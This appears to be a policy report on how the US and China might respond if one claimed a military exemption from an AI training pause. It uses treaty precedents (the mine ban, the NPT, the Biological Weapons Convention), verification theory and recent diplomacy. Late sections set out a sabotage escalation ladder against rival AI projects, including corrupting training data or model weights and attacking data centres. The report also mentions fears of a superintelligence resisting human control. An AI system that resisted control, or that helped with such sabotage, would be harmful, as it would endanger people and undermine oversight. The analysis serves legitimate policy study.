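The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Russia, China and the United States never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines there on a huge scale, treaty members on NATO's eastern edge began to question whether they should do without anti-personnel mines.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Finland announced the same intention on 1 April. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. All five governments gave notice within about five months of the ministers' recommendation, which is unusually quick for withdrawals from a humanitarian treaty.

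Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, which had never signed it, and not because another party had claimed an exemption. But they did make it easier for each other to leave. The first four acted together, so none had to take the blame for going first, and Finland could then present its decision as normal. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty, so neither the border nor NATO membership alone decided whether a country left.

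Ukraine's case is closer to a military exemption. The treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations instead. The treaty does not provide for suspension either, and several parties objected. But Ukraine was fighting an invader that used the same weapon, and few governments wanted to punish Ukraine.

### One withdrawal nobody copied

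Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. A party may leave with three months' notice on grounds of "extraordinary events", the same grounds as in the AI drafts. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, blaming American hostility, and said the withdrawal would take effect the next day. It counted the notice period from an earlier withdrawal, which it had suspended in 1993 with one day to go. It also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, but it tested one on 9 October 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not accept the withdrawal as legitimate, and he leaves open how to handle a disputed exit from an AI agreement as well.

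Japan and South Korea, the two neighbours with most to fear, did not follow. Japan owns tonnes of plutonium separated from reactor fuel and could probably build a bomb quickly. South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s but stopped under American pressure, and polls have found that around 70% of its public want a bomb. Both countries rely instead on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

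That promise had to be renewed. In January 2023 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said publicly that his country might have to build its own nuclear weapons. In April the United States gave South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the NPT.

### Submarine reactors

The NPT also has a gap that works as a military exemption, because it bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear engines for warships. International inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, but the standard inspection agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection while using it to fuel a submarine. That fuel can be uranium enriched enough for a bomb.

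No country used this allowance for decades, although Canada considered it in the late 1980s and Brazil has long worked on its own nuclear-powered submarine. In September 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. China protested that this would spread bomb material. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, and says it will receive sealed reactors that need no refuelling, so that stealing the fuel would be impractical.

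After the United States agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, South Korea asked for similar help, and Trump approved it in October 2025. Seoul had wanted such submarines well before the Australian deal, and North Korea had announced plans for its own, so the deal is only part of the explanation. But it did make the request harder for Washington to refuse. The conditions that made the Australian deal tolerable, such as sealed reactors and a trusted owner, do not automatically apply to the next applicant. A narrow military exemption to an AI pause could spread the same way, as allies ask for what another ally received.

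### Protective work under the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the closest match to a pause with a defensive exemption. Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters could not ban all dangerous germs, because doctors need them to develop vaccines and armies need them to test masks and detectors. Whether a laboratory's work is legal therefore depends on its purpose, and the convention created no inspectors to check this.

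The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. Officials judged that germ weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that developing them would show poorer states how to build a cheap equivalent. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, estimated that the whole programme employed some 60,000 people at its height. Its factories could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a war.

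The outside world had one strong clue, an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 60 people in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city with a closed military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak. Outside scientists could not settle the matter until the early 1990s, when a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

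Soviet officials told themselves that their programme was defensive. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only when he toured the old American sites in late 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. The Americans may have encouraged this mistaken belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote that US counterintelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. No one has shown that the reports drove Soviet decisions, but pretending to have a forbidden programme gives a rival a reason to start one.

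The United States did not respond by making germ weapons, even after 1989. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and the three governments arranged visits to each other's sites. The visits stopped in 1994, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Washington could be patient because it had a nuclear deterrent, did not want germ weapons, and learned the truth as the Soviet state was collapsing.

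The American projects revealed in 2001 raise a different difficulty because the government sincerely regarded them as defensive. On 4 September, *The New York Times* described three. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse and filled with harmless material, to see how well it spread its contents. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. Military intelligence planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported, because it might defeat the American vaccine.

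Each project addressed a reasonable question about defence but required a step that an attacker would also take. The bomb was the most doubtful legally. The convention allows germs and toxins for protective purposes, but a separate paragraph bans weapons designed to deliver them for hostile purposes and contains no protective exception. Government lawyers disagreed about whether a test model counted as one. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that parties make to reassure each other.

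The timing made matters worse, because in July 2001, six weeks before the article, the Bush administration had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention. The protocol had taken more than six years of talks. The administration argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing American biodefence and company secrets. Its motives were probably what it claimed, but the rejection and the article together gave foreign officials grounds for suspicion. If Russia or Iran had built a germ bomb and refused inspection, Americans would hardly have accepted the explanation that the work was "protective".

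No state openly used the projects to justify an offensive programme, and nearly every country is still a member of the convention, but the allowance for protective work did damage in other ways. Within weeks of the article, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, though a later scientific review found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it. In 2022 Russia accused American-funded public health laboratories in Ukraine of weapons work and complained to the Security Council, where only China voted with it. The allowance let a state that had run the largest known violation accuse others of violating the convention, which had no inspectors who could refute the charge.

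The limit on quantities in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention carries over to AI only in part. Vaccine research needs small amounts of a germ while a weapon stockpile needs tonnes, so quantity is a rough guide to purpose. During an AI pause, the amount of chips and compute could serve as a similar guide. But the owner of a trained model can run as many copies as their chips allow, so a single training run within the "protective" allowance could produce as much capability as an offensive programme would need.

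### Why some states followed and others held back

In most of the cases where states followed, they faced an equal and hostile rival. Russia and the United States were such rivals over missiles, as were the United States and Japan over battleships. The same act caused little alarm when a friend did it, as Britain's response to American battleships shows. North Korea was hostile but poor and isolated, and the sanctions that followed its nuclear tests made leaving the treaty look unattractive. The mine-ban withdrawals are the exception, because the five states were much weaker than the enemy they feared. The United States and China are close enough in AI, and suspicious enough of each other, to resemble the missile and battleship cases.

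Rivals also moved faster when they could see what they would gain or lose. Finland and Poland saw daily in Ukraine what mines do to infantry. Russia could wait after 2002 because the American defences barely existed. In 1938, however, the Americans acted on almost no visible evidence, and Japan's refusal to answer was enough. A closed military data centre would put a rival in Hull's position, except that a training run takes months and a battleship takes years to build.

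Having a weapons programme ready made it easier for states to act, and may have affected when they acted more than whether they did. Russia dropped its moratorium once the Oreshnik missile was entering production. Finland left the mine ban treaty without a stockpile, having destroyed about a million mines after joining, but mines are simple to make. Japan had most of what it needed for a bomb and still did not build one. The United States and China would enter a pause with large clusters and trained researchers, so lack of preparation would not delay either of them for long.

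Allied guarantees are the best explanation for restraint in Japan and South Korea, which had a nuclear-armed neighbour and the skills to build nuclear weapons. They did not stop the five NATO members from leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Japan can rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building its own, but allied troops who take weeks to arrive cannot replace a minefield on the first day of an invasion. For AI, a guarantee would work only if the protector could use its own systems to defend an ally in time, for example by repairing the ally's networks during a cyberattack. Japan or South Korea might accept an American exemption on those terms, but China has no stronger ally to rely on.

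## Whether mutual restraint on military AI can last

Mutual restraint means that rivals hold back because the others do, with or without a treaty. The United States and China have no stronger ally to protect them, so they are likely to hold back on military AI only if each can check that the other is doing the same, or if both fear the consequences of a race. Theories of arms control suggest that such restraint will be hard to sustain for AI, though fear of losing control of the technology could make it easier.

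### What inspectors might learn

Rivals who agree to stop an arms race can both save money, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is the military information that inspections reveal. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect.

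In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep an agreement without any inspectors if

[λ + *τ*(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*A* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where *λ* is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, *A* is the advantage that success would bring, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose, where *S* is the total value of the agreement to both parties and *τ* is the chance that the rival's spies and satellites notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

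The next table uses invented numbers, with λ at 0.1 and *k* at 1, to show how good the spies and satellites must be.

| Advantage from cheating (*A*) | Detection needed if *S* is 20 | Detection needed if *S* is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17% | 3% |
| 150 | 67% | 28% |
| 250 | No level is enough | 56% |

The more a state could gain by cheating, the better its rival must be at catching it, and beyond some point no amount of detection is enough. A government that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage is close to that point.

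If spies and satellites cannot verify compliance with an arms limit, inspectors have to, and the inspected state must remain secure despite what they learn. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain resisted general inspections partly for that reason. By contrast, the great powers were able to limit large warships for over a decade because spies could check the shipyards.

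Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq was not hiding a weapons programme when it obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War. It obstructed them because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Rivals could likewise wrongly suspect a defence ministry of hiding AI work after it had closed its data centres during a pause.

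Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed narrower ones. Inspectors could monitor one missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. An AI equivalent would report how much compute a cluster had used for a training run without revealing the code or data. The automated checks that Scher and colleagues suggest for sensitive sites could work this way.

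The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is closer to a pause with closed military sites. Inspectors had wide access to reactors and enrichment plants, but the deal did not provide for monitoring the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman reply to critics of this gap that Iran might never have agreed to full access, because it could have given the United States valuable targeting information. A government that wanted a military exemption to an AI pause could make the same argument. But Iran also needed uranium to make a bomb, and inspectors were monitoring that, whereas a closed military data centre could contain everything that a forbidden training run needs.

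Coe and Vaynman name three things that should make inspection easier to accept: a neutral inspectorate, better sensors, and rivals whose societies are open enough to observe from outside. Only the inspectorate looks promising for AI, because satellites cannot see what a data centre's chips are computing and outsiders can see far less of China's government than of America's. Even an inspectorate has to convince both sides that it won't leak what it learns, and the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq.

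### Where civilian and military AI look the same

Mutual restraint is harder to sustain with some technologies than with others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. They call the first quality distinguishability, an idea Jervis applied to the difference between attack and defence.

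| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles. States have many ways to check an agreement. | Warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspections. |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology. States accept strict inspections because a reactor reveals little about the rest of the armed forces. | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems. States have almost never agreed on limits. |

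Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors need deep access to tell a weapon from a civilian product, but that access would expose secrets about everything else that uses the technology.

They apply the theory to AI in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They place AI firmly in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries or coordinate a drone attack, and an army could switch it from one use to the other in hours. They reject proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. They argue that inspectors checking a leading AI model would probably need its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it.

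A compute cap avoids part of this difficulty because it does not depend on purpose. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about tanks between the world wars. Governments could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that inspectors would not have had to judge whether a factory was meant for tanks, but the economic cost would have been enormous. Governments that agree to an AI pause accept that kind of cost. An inspector who finds a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP does not need to know what the model is for, because the run is forbidden either way.

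Under a military exemption, inspectors who found a large training run would again have to establish its purpose. They would need to determine whether it belonged to the exempt programme, whether that programme was doing what its government claimed, and whether a company was using the exemption to develop its own products. The exemption would therefore make the pause harder to verify even if no rival copied it, and would push the agreement into the dead zone that a general cap had partly avoided.

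### When the weapon also threatens its owner

Both theories assume that a new weapon is good for the state that gets it. That is roughly true of a battleship but may not be true of a very capable AI system that its builders cannot control. If the two governments believed that a race could destroy them both, they would value an agreement far more than the money it saved.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, this belief raises *S*, because the race that follows a failed agreement is worse for everyone. In the table, if cheating is worth 150, doubling *S* from 20 to 40 cuts the detection needed from 67% to 28%. Fear of losing control would also lower *A*, since a system that might turn on its owner is worth less. If *A* fell to 60 as well, a 3% chance of detection would be enough. Governments that shared the fear could accept inspections that are much too weak for an ordinary arms treaty.

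Fear of defeat has the opposite effect because it raises *A*. James Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues gives a reason to think that leaders overestimate *A*. He argues that AGI will not let a state safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never rehearse such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its computers from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still deter invasion, so it can wait when a rival claims an exemption. His argument is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

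Karl Mueller warns in the same volume that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. The evidence for a shared fear is mixed. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". But Frudd reports that Trump repeated to reporters after the same meeting that whoever wins at AI wins.

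The phrase "human control" also covers two worries. A general who insists on it may want a person to approve each attack, while a researcher may mean that people must be able to stop a system that resists them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expressed the second worry on 22 November 2026, when he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people (VOA). Only the second worry gives a government reason to stop training, because a leader concerned solely about machines firing weapons can keep a person in the chain of command and continue building stronger models.

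### From Lima to Shenzhen

The clearest promise concerns nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The promise was easy to make because neither country wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither gave up a weapon. Under it, an AI system could still analyse warning signals or recommend targets before a person decides. In February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of agreement, but noted signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

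Broader promises have drawn less support. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles (Asia Financial). The United States and China did not sign. The principles, which are not legally binding, include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States had endorsed a vaguer "blueprint for action" with about 60 other countries at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies.

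The signatories agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI only "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide when to withhold it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be at a disadvantage against adversaries.

The same reluctance appeared within the United States that month. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, did not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Pentagon officials said they had no plans to do either but wanted a contract allowing every lawful use, because they did not think a supplier should limit military operations. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered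 federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar safeguards. Anthropic sued in March.

The dispute was more about who had the right to set the limit than about the limit itself. A government that objects to such a term in a contract with its own supplier is unlikely to welcome it in a treaty with a rival. The dispute also shows that one company's refusal offers little protection when a competitor is ready to take the contract. Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down faces the same difficulty, since the armed forces can buy from any company that does not join.

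In November 2026 Trump and Xi went further than the Lima statement, at least in words. The day after they met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should start without human involvement. These are three different rules. Under the last, a commander could approve a campaign and then let a machine choose every target.

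VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so in a dispute the two sides would have only an American official's interview to consult. Xi's remark about human control, as Xinhua reported it, is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima statement did, but it is harder to hold either government to it.

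The most ambitious effort ended in Geneva two days after the Shenzhen meeting. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, were meant to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding.

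Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she conceded that it could be viewed less favorably. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that campaigners blamed Russia most for the outcome. Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate elsewhere and accept one that the military powers don't join, as the countries that wrote the Mine Ban Treaty did. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the states most likely to build them. The Mine Ban Treaty has already lost members that feared an enemy outside it.

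### Limits on use in a race for capability

All of these promises concern how armed forces use AI in war, and none limits how capable the systems may become, how much compute a government may use to train them or who may inspect the work. The United States and China could therefore keep them all while racing to build superintelligence. Bessent described the race and human control of military operations as "two very different" matters.

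This separation makes the promises easier to keep, because a state gives up little power by keeping a person in charge of launching an attack. It also means the promises offer no reassurance about a military exemption. Suppose the Pentagon claimed one and told Beijing that humans would approve every major use of the resulting models. That could lower the risk of an accidental war, but Chinese leaders would still not know how strong the models were, whether they could break into Chinese networks on an officer's order, or whether the Pentagon could control them.

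A race could also weaken the promises without anyone breaking them. Faster systems leave people less time to check what a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. An officer with eight seconds to accept a recommendation would still count as "involved", so a state could comply with the limit without preserving the human judgement it was meant to protect.

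Rivals could not easily detect that a state had begun letting AI choose targets, because a missile leaves the same crater whether a person or a program picked the target. The evidence is in the attacker's computers and command posts, which no state will open to inspectors in a war. A compute cap is easier to verify, because inspectors can at least count chips and examine data centres in peacetime.

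### What the experts expect

Few experts on arms control expect a treaty that limits military AI itself. The editors of the Perry World House volume say its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, but the contributors differ on what should replace it. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is the speed of the race, which encourages cutting corners on safety, and he wants common standards with checks and incentives. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which no government knows what its rivals have built, and she suggests that a faster and more open race could be more stable. If Kreps is right, a pause that left secret military projects running could be especially dangerous, because it would prolong that uncertainty while the most important work stayed hidden.

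Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might mark military models with a digital signature, run them on separate hardware or require them to show how they reached a decision. Members would refuse to share military AI with states that did not follow the rules. Companies would join for the same reasons chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, such as fear of losing markets.

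The proposal could help with drones and other weapons that civilians also use in some form, but it would not restore a pause, because a model marked as military can be as powerful as its owner likes. Vaynman and Volpe also write that for such a cartel to work, members must be unable to hide an advantage for long and must have little to gain from cheating. They assume that companies will keep leading AI development in public and that no state will gain much by reaching AGI first. A secret, exempt military project would undermine the assumption of openness, and its sponsors would be unlikely to fund it unless they expected a large advantage.

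Others want narrower safeguards between the United States and China. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in September 2026 after taking part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents.

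Jiang supports the hotline because automated defences could start a fight that nobody ordered. One country's system might respond to suspicious activity on its network, the other country might mistake the response for an attack, and both could retaliate within minutes. A call could establish that the first move was an accident. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officials would answer. They refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days.

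Neither government has endorsed these proposals, though the dialogue and incident channel they announced in September cover part of them. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ even in the dialogue's name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, and the Chinese government an "AI" one. The difference may be harmless, but it supports Jiang's concern about definitions.

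Domestic political change could help or hurt mutual restraint. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A change of leader can also end an informal promise. The Shenzhen understanding depends on two leaders, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

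### Signs that restraint is holding

Repeating a promise is weak evidence of restraint, because a government that meant to break it would repeat it too. The absence of known violations is also weak evidence if outsiders could not recognise one. Better evidence comes from conduct that would be difficult or awkward for a government that intended to cheat, and this evidence differs between using military AI and training it.

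The most useful early sign that limits on use will last would be a written text in English and Chinese that defines a "major" military action and specifies what the human must do. Domestic rules would strengthen it. A Pentagon directive already requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can change its own directive. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June 2026 to preserve human responsibility in American military systems, but Congress has not passed it. A law would be harder to abandon quietly than a directive. China could publish a comparable order to its own forces.

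Budgets and weapons would help show whether each side is keeping to its limits. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. If that command cancelled a useful system because no person could supervise it properly, Beijing would have evidence that the limit had some effect. Beijing could reasonably conclude that a commitment to keep people "involved" meant very little if the command fielded weapons too fast for anyone to supervise. Another test that needs no inspectors is whether officials answer calls on the incident channel during a minor accident, before a serious one happens.

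To tell whether restraint on training was holding, a rival would need advance reports of large runs, access to military data centres on the same terms as civilian ones, and a count of chips to check against factory sales. It could also watch whether leading researchers kept publishing and changing jobs. Letting inspectors return after a false accusation would be especially good evidence of restraint, because the accused state would have had an excuse to shut them out.

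## Choosing a response other than copying

If the United States claimed a military exemption, copying it would be easy for China's leaders to defend at home. They could instead ask questions, claim a limited exemption of their own, restrict trade, threaten sabotage, suspend some of their duties under the pause, or leave the pause. These alternatives are listed roughly from those that would preserve the most of the pause to those that would preserve the least. The United States would have the same options if China claimed the exemption, though the two governments have different means of pressure.

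### Asking for an explanation

Beijing could begin with the clarification and challenge inspection procedures in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Washington would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council then ordered an inspection, Washington would have 24 hours to open the site, during which officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

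A rival loses very little by asking first. If the council voted at once, the question and the inspection would take six days. An exempt project running on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, would reach about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. That is 18 times the cap but less than 4% of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4.

Washington could safely wait even longer than Beijing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies could deliberately slow down without losing their lead, partly because each step up in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. If that is right, a Chinese exemption would take a long time to erase the American lead.

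A claimant could drag out the process, because an inspected state can reject proposed inspectors and doesn't have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But even an evasive answer is useful, because it commits the claimant to a stated purpose that later evidence may contradict.

The treaty deadlines also matter because Washington and Beijing have little practice at talking in a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* points out that Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, and that Chinese leaders have no similar experience. By mid-November 2026 the talks on AI had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

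Asking about an exemption could speed a cascade of further exemptions if Beijing received a poor answer and then did nothing, because other governments would conclude that they could claim exemptions without consequences. Beijing could reduce that risk by announcing, when it asks, the date on which it would take a further step.

### Making a matching claim with limits

Beijing could claim the same right but use less of it. It could keep its site to 1,000 chips, admit inspectors and let the claim lapse when the American exemption ended. Chinese generals and companies could then answer the charge that their government had accepted unequal terms, and Beijing would have something to give up in a negotiation.

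If Beijing claimed a limited exemption, it could no longer argue that exemptions breach the pause. Other governments might also treat the limited claim as a full one, which would give a state waiting for a second exemption the precedent it wanted. Beijing could instead announce a claim that takes effect in four months unless Washington accepts limits. Only one exempt project would be running in the meantime, so a third state would have less precedent for its own claim.

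### Restricting trade and chips

China has already used trade pressure successfully against Washington. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for many high-tech products. Suppliers to American car makers ran short within weeks, which helped bring Trump to talks with Xi in Busan, according to analysts cited in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit*. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* also says Chinese retaliation made Trump back down in the trade war.

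Restricting rare earth exports is an especially suitable response to a military exemption because precision-guided missiles and drones contain rare earths, so the pressure would reach the ministry that claimed the exemption. American data centres also rely on Chinese components, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The cluster in the worked example would need 167 days to match Grok 4's compute, so shortages that appeared within weeks could hurt before the project caught up with the frontier.

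Washington's main leverage over China is access to chips. On 16 November 2026 it announced a rule against overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But the more Washington restricts chips beforehand, the less it can withhold when China claims an exemption. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a middle path. Washington would also lose its leverage if it traded the controls for other concessions. China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, which will make a cut-off less harmful to it over time.

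*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring China into a deal to slow AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. An American military exemption would create such a deal, because the United States would keep advancing while China stood still. China could then throttle trade itself until the United States accepted limits. A government can adjust trade restrictions by degrees to reward a partial concession, which it cannot do with a missile strike.

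Trade restrictions also hurt exporters in the country that imposes them, and they cannot take away chips that the exempt project already owns. They could speed a cascade of exemptions, because the target could cite them as proof that foreign hostility made its exemption necessary, and any state considering a future exemption would learn to stockpile chips first.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. The rival could lose control of its system and endanger every state, or keep control and dominate the others. In their view, other states would sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage should deter anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff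 in which neither side dares to strike first. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read developers' messages and learn how the project works.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data, damage the model's weights or make chips fail more often.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
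4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit the data centre or its power supply.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want rivals to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also put large data centres far from cities and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. The inspections would help states avoid attacking sites that only run consumer services.

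*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would ban. A military exemption would fit that prediction. The paper also warns that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals' bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, could supply that threat during a pause.

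*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the deterrence argument into three premises: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, that China will therefore use sabotage to prevent it, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Suppose an official thinks the first premise is 80% likely, the second 60% likely if the first is true, and the third 50% likely if both are. The implied chance that all three are true is only 24%, even though none looks far-fetched on its own.

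There is historical evidence against the second premise. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building an atomic bomb in the 1940s or a hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, even though American leaders feared both. A military exemption also weakens the first premise, because the exempt project might be much more modest than a bid for superintelligence.

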